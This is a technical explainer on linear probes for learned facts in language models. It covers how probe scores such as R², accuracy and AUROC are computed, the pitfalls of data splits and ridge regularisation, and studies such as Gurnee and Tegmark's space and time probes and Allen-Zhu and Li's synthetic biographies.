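# Linear probes for learned facts in language models: what a share of variance measures and where it breaks down

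## The residual stream, learned facts and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that estimates a property from the internal state of a neural network. For example, a researcher might give a language model many prompts, each naming a city, and record the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The researcher then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that matches each city's known latitude, without changing the model. If the same weighted sum also comes close for cities not used in the fitting, the model's internal state contains latitude in a form that simple arithmetic can recover.

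Researchers often report probe results as a share of variance explained, such as 80% of the variance in latitude. At least three different calculations are described this way, and they can give widely different results for the same model, so the share should not simply be read as the portion of the fact that the model "represents".

Probing is appealing partly because it does not rely on the model's output. A model can miss a question because of its wording, or get it right by luck. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes on a model's internal state as it processed a name, before it generated any text, to predict how accurately it would answer questions about the named subject. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the popularity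 of the subject's Wikipedia page. Such predictions could help decide in advance when a model needs a document to consult or should decline the question.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same at every position, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, in these models only from earlier ones. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall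 of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write in an equation that leaves out normalisation:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention sublayer's output and $m_i^{\ell}$ the MLP's.

The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers communicate only by reading from it and adding to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates carry no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it,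 would not change the model's behaviour. This is one reason probes take a weighted sum of all the coordinates instead of looking for a single coordinate that stores, say, latitude.

In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for one input. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, produces 280 activations for a ten-token prompt, not counting the ten starting vectors. A probe typically reads one activation per prompt, so a probe score is incomplete without its layer and token position.

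### Learned facts and their recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object; Gottesman and Geva's example is (Napoleon, place of birth, France). A learned fact is a triple that the model acquired in training and that the prompt does not state. If the prompt said that Napoleon was born in France, a probe could find France in the activations merely because the prompt contained the word. Gottesman and Geva used the prompt "This document describes" followed by the name, so anything in the activations about France has to come from the model's weights, apart from what can be inferred from the spelling of the name.

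The standard account of how a fact gets from the weights into the residual stream comes from Geva and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly (for example, "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple"). They proposed three steps. First, early MLP sublayers add many things associated with the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Then the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

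Their evidence for the last two steps came from interventions. When they blocked the prompt's final position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. For the enrichment step, they converted the subject vector into its fifty highest-scoring vocabulary words and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this proportion rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. This build-up makes sense at the last token, which is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others.

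In later work, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's vectors at a given layer, fed that frozen state to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The subject typically had to pass through several layers, and in more than 80% of cases they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. The last token of the name therefore remains a sensible place to put a probe, but a high score at layer 10 does not mean that the fact is stored there.

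### Linear probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio gave the method its name. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) they attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a body. The probe must not disturb what it measures, so training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network's alone. For a numerical label such as latitude, the probe is

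$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a label with several categories, the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the results into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on unseen pictures fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

That fall is possible, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, because probes measure the form of information and not its amount. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with two versions of a photograph of a lion, one as an image and one as a dump of raw file contents. The dump holds more information, but only the image would help a person see the danger and run. The distinction applies strongly to learned facts. The string "Napoleon" already identifies the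 man, so anyone with an encyclopaedia could find his birthplace from the raw tokens. The model's layers do the lookup and put the result where a linear readout can reach it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probing to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a neuroscience method that applies linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a person is perceiving or thinking about. Each reading in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can record every activation in a language model exactly.

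Research on learned facts uses two kinds of probe. A content probe predicts a fact's value, such as a year, place or employer, while a truth probe predicts whether a statement or answer is correct. One kind could work on a model where the other fails, so their scores are not interchangeable.

Both sorts of probe need held-out data. An activation from a mid-sized model has around 4,000 numbers, so a linear regression on it has around 4,000 adjustable weights. With only 1,000 cities, the regression can almost always match every latitude perfectly, and it can match a list of random numbers just as well. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set and score it on a separate test set, often using a third set to make choices such as which layer to probe. For learned facts, all the examples about one subject have to go in the same set. If Napoleon appears in both the training and test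 sets under different wordings, the probe can score well on the test examples about him just by recognising his name.

### Scoring a probe

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. The coefficient of determination, R², compares a probe's squared errors with that spread. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) applies it to probes; for $n$ items it comes to

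$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(y_1 - \hat{y}_1)^2 + \dots + (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{(y_1 - \bar{y})^2 + \dots + (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the true values, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_n$ are the probe's predictions and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0.

Take five held-out cities, with a mean latitude of 36 degrees, and two invented probes:

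| City | True latitude | Squared distance from mean | Probe A predicts | Squared error | Probe B predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | −1 | 1,369 | 11 | 144 | 20 | 441 |
| Cairo | 30 | 36 | 34 | 16 | 60 | 900 |
| Rome | 42 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Paris | 49 | 169 | 52 | 9 | 30 | 361 |
| Oslo | 60 | 576 | 50 | 100 | 45 | 225 |
| Sum | | 2,186 | | 273 | | 2,951 |

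Probe A scores 1 − 273/2,186, or about 0.88. Probe B scores 1 − 2,951/2,186, or about −0.35. The negative score means that probe B did worse than answering "36" for every city. An ordinary least-squares fit cannot score below zero on its own training data, because setting its weights to zero and predicting the mean would already score zero. This guarantee does not hold on new data, where a probe that has memorised its training cities can score arbitrarily far below zero.

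Nairobi alone accounts for well over half of the total spread. Removing it while keeping Probe A's other four predictions the same lowers R² from 0.88 to 0.73, even though the average squared error also falls. R² describes a probe on a particular set of cities, so two studies that test the same model on different lists can report different values without either being wrong.

Probes that predict categories need a measure other than share of variance, such as accuracy, the fraction of items the probe labels correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the score from always guessing the same answer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each relation to predict the first token of the answer from the activation at the last subject token. On facts from Wikipedia that the models could already recall, the probes ranked the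 right token first, out of the entire vocabulary, in 53 to 55% of cases at the best layer. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14 to 18% of cases.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its behaviour, fits a truth probe at every layer on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC. Neither accuracy nor AUROC is a share of variance, and an AUROC of 0.8 does not mean that the model has learned 80% of the facts.

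### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for expecting a weighted sum to work is the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature is any property of the input that a researcher might want to measure. The hypothesis is false if it covers all features, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but almost no result could refute it if it covers only some. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim, which is consistent with the change in R² when Nairobi was removed from the list.

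The hypothesis also runs two claims together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call them linear representation and linear accessibility. The first concerns how the model writes. Each feature has a fixed direction $a_i$, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value $z_i$:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, a_i$$

Linear accessibility requires that we can read each feature with a probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot x$ is close to $z_i$.

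A good probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one along which the model writes the fact, because the probe also has to cancel other features that overlap with it. Suppose a toy model with two dimensions writes latitude along (1, 0) and longitude along (1, 1). Oslo, at about 60 degrees north and 11 degrees east, gets the activation 60(1, 0) + 11(1, 1) = (71, 11). A probe along latitude's own direction, (1, 0), returns 71 because it also picks up the 11 from longitude. A probe along (1, −1) cancels longitude and returns 60.

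If the model also writes a third feature, population, along (0, 1), the representation is still linear, but no probe vector can read latitude and ignore both of the other features, because two dimensions do not leave enough room. Models can partly avoid this problem when only a few features are active at once, which makes superposition (the storage of more features than there are dimensions) workable. Under Garg and colleagues' bounds, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features for a nonlinear decoder, but roughly with the square of that number for a linear one. A linear probe can therefore fail on a fact that the model did write along a direction.

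Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and a successful probe is evidence only of the first. A probe can recover latitude from the residual stream even if the model's output never depends on it.

### Three figures that pass for a share

"Representation share" is a loose name for any variance figure that someone interprets as how much of a fact a model represents. At least three figures fit this description.

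Decoding R² is the fraction of the fact's variance on held-out items that a probe predicts from activations. Probe A's 0.88 is a decoding R². *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses it to measure "the extent to which the features are linearly represented", and most probing papers that report an R² mean decoding R².

Activation share, or reverse R², is the fraction of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the fact accounts for. The regression predicts the activations from the fact, rather than the fact from the activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show in image models that decoding R² can be close to 1 while activation share is small. For example, a probe could read latitude almost perfectly even if most of the variation in activations between cities has nothing to do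 with latitude. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a study of small networks that predict random walks on a grid, also fits its probes in both directions, since whether position can be decoded from the activations is a separate question from whether position accounts for them.

The third figure is one fact's R² divided by the sum of the R² values for several facts. If probes score 0.6 for a person's year of birth, 0.3 for the latitude of their birthplace and 0.3 for their height, the share for year of birth is half. Adding a fourth fact that scores 0.6 lowers that share to a third, even though the model and the probe for year of birth haven't changed.

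## Fitting a linear probe to a fact's value

Fitting a content probe and scoring it on new items gives a decoding R². Several later studies of places and dates copy the procedure that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* on models of up to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to "extract an actual map of the world", and a linear probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places the probe was not trained on.

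Earlier attempts had worked less well. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from several small models. All the models beat the baseline, but GPT-2 was the worst on almost every test, and Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, often had the lowest error. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weaker results to scale, since the largest model in that study had 345 million parameters and earlier work had covered only a few hundred well-known cities.

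### Collecting names and storing activations

The first step is to collect names with known values. Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets:

| Dataset | Entries | Value to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
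| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | (a full headline) |

The lists were meant to include only names that a model could plausibly know. Each world place needed a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years, and the list of historical figures included only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. The world places come from English Wikipedia, so they lean towards English-speaking countries and include far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than anywhere else. R² depends on which items are in the list, so these choices affect the result.

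The wording of a name also affects what a probe measures. About a quarter of the names of world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have read the word "Iowa" itself, so Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to "Iowa's Dallas County". This only partly fixes the problem, because the last token can still attend to "Iowa's". The prompt still names the state for these places, so only the position within the state is strictly a learned fact.

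The next step is to run every name through the frozen model and save the residual stream at each name's last token after each layer. For $n$ names and a residual stream of width $d$, this produces one table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns per layer. Meta's Llama-2 7B has a width of 4,096, so the world places alone fill about 160 million cells per layer. All the fitting uses these saved tables, without running the model again.

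Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, put each place name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and read the activation at the last token of X. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, the words after X cannot affect that activation. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reads the activation at the position from which the model generates its answer, and fits a small neural network in place of a linear probe.

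### Splitting the entities

Gurnee and Tegmark held out 20% of the world places for testing, while *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* held out half of its filtered version of their data. How entities are assigned to the training and test sets matters more than the sizes of the sets.

A random split can put closely related items in both the training and test sets. For example, New York University has many buildings in the New York City dataset, each with its own entry and nearly the same coordinates. If some of them are in the training set, the probe can predict the coordinates of the rest just from their link to the university. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all locations in one complex on the same side of the split. They did the same with all works by one creator, since the name of a singer whose career lasted five years narrows down the date of every song.

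*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such a leak can be for a truth probe. The dataset has several questions about each scientist, and a small nonlinear probe was trained to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was about 0.64 when all questions about a scientist were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.81 when the questions were split at random. The two evaluations also averaged over splits differently, so the gap may not be entirely due to leakage, but it is large enough to make a weak probe look useful.

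Places pose an additional problem because neighbours resemble each other even when they share no name. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026), a study of camera data for farm vehicles, reviews the same issue in mapping, where a random test point often has a near-duplicate in the training set. The usual remedy is to hold out whole locations. The paper also cites the counterargument that these blocked tests greatly underestimate accuracy inside a region that the training data already covers. The right split depends on the question, since a random split estimates how well the probe places another French town after training on hundreds of them, while holding out France tests whether it can place French towns after training on none.

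### Ridge regression

Most studies of this kind fit the probe by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let $A$ be the table of training activations for one layer, $Y$ the table of true values, and $W$ the probe's weights, with one column each for latitude and longitude. The fitted weights are

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

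The first term is the sum of squared errors, the second is the sum of squared weights multiplied by the penalty $\lambda$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The closed form on the right gives the weights directly, without gradual training. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. The constant $b$ from the probe equation is missing because it is usually left unpenalised. Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization* that subtracting the means from $A$ and $Y$ beforehand achieves this.

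The penalty is needed because activations have thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated. Without it, least squares can give correlated coordinates huge weights of opposite sign, which fit chance patterns in the training set and fail on new names. Even with about 31,700 world places for training, there are fewer than eight places per weight in Llama-2 7B and about four in Llama-2 70B, whose residual stream is twice as wide.

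Ridge does not shrink everything equally. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If $d_j^2$ is the sum of squared training activations along component $j$, after centring, ridge multiplies the least-squares fit along that component by

$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + \lambda}$$

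With $\lambda = 100$, a component with $d_j^2 = 10{,}000$ keeps 99% of its contribution, one with $d_j^2 = 100$ keeps half, and one with $d_j^2 = 1$ keeps 1%. This shrinkage helps when the small components are mostly noise. But if a model encodes a fact along a direction where its activations vary little, the penalty suppresses the fact along with the noise. This problem becomes serious for weak scores.

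The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in one layer were ten times as large, the same $\lambda$ would have a hundredth of the effect. Each layer therefore needs its own $\lambda$.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set. For each candidate $\lambda$, this method predicts every training entity with a probe fitted to all the others, and then keeps the $\lambda$ with the smallest total squared error. Done literally, it would take more than 31,000 fits per candidate. For ridge regression, a shortcut gives the same answer from a single fit:

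$$y_i - \hat{y}_i^{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{1 - H_{ii}}, \qquad H = A(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top$$

Here $\hat{y}_i^{(-i)}$ is the prediction for entity $i$ from a probe fitted without it, and $H_{ii}$ measures how much the entity's own label affects its prediction in the ordinary fit. If the ordinary fit misses a town by 2 degrees and $H_{ii}$ is 0.5, a probe fitted without that town would miss it by 4 degrees.

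scikit-learn's *RidgeCV*, a standard software routine, does this by default, but its default list of penalties contains only 0.1, 1 and 10. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 on the same world places and historical figures. When the best value is the largest or smallest on the list, the list is too short. Leave-one-out also has the weakness of a random split. If a town's neighbours stay in the training set, the procedure rewards a probe for recognising them and may settle on too small a penalty.

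Finally, the researcher multiplies the test entities' activations by $\hat{W}$, adds the constant back and computes R² from the predictions.

### Scores at 60% depth

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and probes on larger models scored higher. Probes on Llama-2 scored well above those on Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Llama-2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

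For Llama-2, they also compared linear probes with a nonlinear one, a small network with 256 hidden units. These are the decoding R² values on held-out entities, 60% of the way through the layers:

| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 13B linear | 13B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
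| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The reported values are reliable. Barenholtz found an R² of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures with Llama-2 7B, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 0.218 for New York City.

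Errors can be large even when R² is high if the values cover a wide range. Barenholtz's probe had an R² of 0.78 on the death years of historical figures, which span nearly 2,800 years, but its median error was 95 years. In New York City the range is only a few dozen kilometres, so an error that would hardly matter on the world map would be very large there. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low scores for the city because most of the places are obscure. They also took the 70B model's lead as a hint that still larger models might contain detailed maps of individual cities, but *How High Is 0.6?* later reached 0.33 from the spelling of the names alone.

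The nonlinear probe did better in only nine of the eighteen comparisons, and never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that the values are linearly decodable. The weaker conclusion is safer. Similar scores from the two probes show that a weighted sum is enough to recover most of what either can find, but they give little evidence about the directions along which the model writes. On Llama-2 7B, the nonlinear probe has over a million weights, and its drop from 0.564 to 0.467 on the headlines looks more like overfitting than a fact about the model's geometry.

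Godey and colleagues tested a much wider range of models on the same world dataset, including GPT-2, OPT and BERT, and again found that scores rose with model size. Scores also varied a good deal between regions. As the Pythia models grew, error fell on every continent but became more uneven across countries relative to the average error. Error was somewhat lower for countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of Pythia's training text.

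### Changing the prompt and shrinking the probe

To test whether probe scores depend on incidental details of the prompt, Gurnee and Tegmark put various texts in front of the names. Asking for the fact outright ("What is the latitude and longitude of …") or hinting that the place was in New York made little or no difference. To their surprise, ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores somewhat, probably because it breaks the names into unfamiliar tokens. Adding a full stop to the headlines and probing that was the only change that clearly helped, which suggests that the model gathers information about a whole sentence at its closing punctuation.

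To check that the probes were not simply exploiting their thousands of weights, they also fitted probes on only the leading principal components of the activations. The rank correlation between predicted and true values, which depends only on their order, rose much faster than R² as they added components. They concluded that space and time account for enough of the variation to show up in the top dozen or so components, and that the probe needs its remaining weights mainly to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. The first few components mostly separated types of entity, such as cities from lakes.

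The same technique helps explain why larger models score higher. Their activations are wider, so their probes have more weights, which could raise their scores. Godey and colleagues tested this by appending a copy of each activation to itself, which doubled its width and made the scores slightly worse. This is a weak test because the copy adds no new information. Ridge regression splits each weight equally between the two copies, which gives the same probe as fitting the original activations with half the penalty. Barenholtz made a more convincing comparison by using 300 principal components from each model. Llama-2 7B still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, against 0.74 and 0.78 for the smaller and narrower Pythia 2.8B.

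### The country-membership objection

None of these checks shows that the model arranges places in anything like a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction $c_k$ of length 1 for each country $k$, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The probe can then use the weights

$$w = \sum_k \bar{y}_k\, c_k$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the average latitude of that country's places in the training set. For any French town, the activation contains the direction for France and almost nothing of the other countries' directions, so the probe returns the French average, perhaps 47 degrees. Paris and Marseille get the same answer. Everything the probe appears to know about geography, including that France is north of Kenya, came from the labels.

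A random split doesn't reveal this trick, because every sizable country appears in the training set. The trick would also be enough for a high score. When Barenholtz gave each held-out place the average coordinates of its true country, he got an R² of 0.96, higher than any probe in the table. His Llama-2 7B probe ordered places within a country only weakly, with correlations between predicted and true coordinates of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

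Holding out a whole country is a better test. If the model stored only which country each town is in, then with France held out, no training activation would contain the direction for France. Ridge puts no weight on a direction missing from its training data, so the probe would predict the same default position for every French town. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years for the dated items. They measured proximity error, the fraction of all entities whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is random.

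| Dataset | Block held out | 7B, random split | 7B, block held out | 70B, random split | 70B, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
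| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Errors for held-out countries more than doubled but stayed far below random, which is hard to explain if the model has only an unrelated feature for each country. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of the predictions, a held-out country tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the training data but in the wrong position. They called this weak evidence that the probes pick up features the model has learned but memorise the conversion to human coordinates.

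It is weak because countries can have more in common than a border. A model could have features for "Scandinavian", "Andean" or "formerly French", and a probe that had learned where the other Scandinavian countries are would put Norway roughly in the right place even if the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a hierarchy of such features would also fit their results. The same explanation could apply to the dates. When the fifteenth century is held out, the probe still trains on the fourteenth and sixteenth, and people from neighbouring centuries have a lot in common.

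Holding out a larger region leaves the probe fewer nearby places to rely on. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, the Llama-2 7B probe scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, against 0.89 for both under a random split. If a single longitude direction worked the same way worldwide, the probe should have passed this test. The failure is compatible with several regional maps that do not share an axis, and also with no map at all. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed at something in between, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place stored as a combination of the nearest ones.

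The model might also use one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, which can be tested by leaving one type of entity out of the probe's training set. The probes transferred fairly well to the missing types, except for songs, films and books. For world places in the 70B model, proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures, held out by occupation, it stayed at 0.149. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation remained high even for these works, so the probe put them in roughly the right order and mainly got the overall offset wrong, because the three types are spread differently over the decades.

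### Space and time neurons

A probe learns its direction from thousands of labels, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs of that direction in the model's own neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP sublayer; it reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. They searched for neurons whose reading or writing direction was close to the probe's, and found several that tracked the location or date of an entity across all the types in a dataset. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Because no one had trained these neurons with coordinates or dates as targets, Gurnee and Tegmark treated their performance as a lower bound on what the model represents, and the probe's as an approximate upper bound.

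They then intervened on a few of them. For a song, a film and a book, they gave the model a prompt ending in "was written in 19" and fixed the layer-19 neuron at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted in all three cases. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer.

In a second experiment, they set single neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points in the text where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these were codes in the Köppen climate classification. In the worst case, the model's loss on the correct code rose by 2.1, which means the code's probability fell about eightfold if the loss uses natural logarithms. Another space neuron mattered most for phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". For one of the time neurons, the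 list was mainly titles of singles and albums from the early 1990s.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one made by Gurnee and Tegmark, who considered the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features. When a prompt ends in "19", an intervention can change little except the decade, and a list of the ten worst cases does not give the neuron's average effect. A neuron that matters for climate codes may be tracking climate rather than latitude. Most importantly, the interventions changed neurons that resemble the probe's direction, not the direction itself, so they do not show that the model relies on the weighted sum that scored 0.881.

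## Probing facts that are known to have been trained in

When a probe misplaces the Borden Avenue Bridge, the model may never have learned where the bridge is, or it may have learned the location in a form the probe cannot decode. Gurnee and Tegmark could not tell which, because Meta has not published Llama-2's training text. Other researchers have avoided this problem by training small models on invented facts, adding false facts to finished models, or searching the training text that a model's developers released.

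### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a unique name, a date and city of birth, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program drew these at random, except for the city of work, which follows from the employer. The spelling of a name is therefore unrelated to the employer, whereas the spelling of a real name often correlates with nationality.

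In the basic version, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order, with the name only in the first. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 memorised these texts, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people ("Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?") and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly. It did best on dates of birth, at 33%. They attribute this to the date always coming straight after the name.

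To find out what had gone wrong, they used two kinds of content probe. In position-based probing, they ran biographies through the frozen model and trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from the last layer's activations at six points, each just before an attribute appears. The first point is the end of "Anya Briar Forger was born on", which comes after the name but before any of the attributes. If a classifier can predict the employer there, the model has linked the employer to the name itself.

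With one biography per person, the employer classifier was about 2% accurate, barely above the 1.5% from always guessing the most common employer. Its accuracy stayed there until the last token before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned which employer follows each combination of date, city, university and major, instead of associating the employer with the name.

More varied biographies changed this. In the table, the middle columns give the accuracy of probes at the first point, for the first token of the attribute, and the last column gives the average over all six kinds of question:

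| Biographies of each person | Birth city | Employer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

For the employer, shuffling the sentences helped far more than rewording them. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer before the university, so the university is no longer a reliable cue, and only the name always comes first.

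In query-based probing, the input is only the person's name between a start token and an end token, without the biography. The classifiers read the last layer at the end token. Their scores closely tracked the accuracy on questions, so a probe's success in reading an attribute from the name was a good predictor of whether fine-tuning could teach the model to state it.

Neither method is quite a linear probe on frozen activations, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear". A bare name is an unusual input for a model that has only seen biographies, so they also trained a small change to the embedding table, which holds the starting vector of every token. The change is the product of two thin matrices. For $V$ tokens, $d$ dimensions and rank $r$, it has

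$$r\,(V + d)$$

adjustable weights. They used rank 2 for position-based probing and rank 16 for query-based probing, which for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens means roughly 100,000 and 800,000 weights. That is enough to raise the suspicion that the employers are stored in the probe. The model trained on single biographies serves as a control, since the same rank-2 update on the same people got about 2% there. Letting the probe adjust the attention sublayers as well did not help it much either.

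Varying some people's biographies also improved a model's recall of facts about people whose biographies did not vary. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned only on questions about those people, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probing also showed that the original group's attributes were more directly tied to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

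A low score from a content probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a fact. The model trained on single biographies could complete nearly all of them correctly, but the probe at the name still scored 2%.

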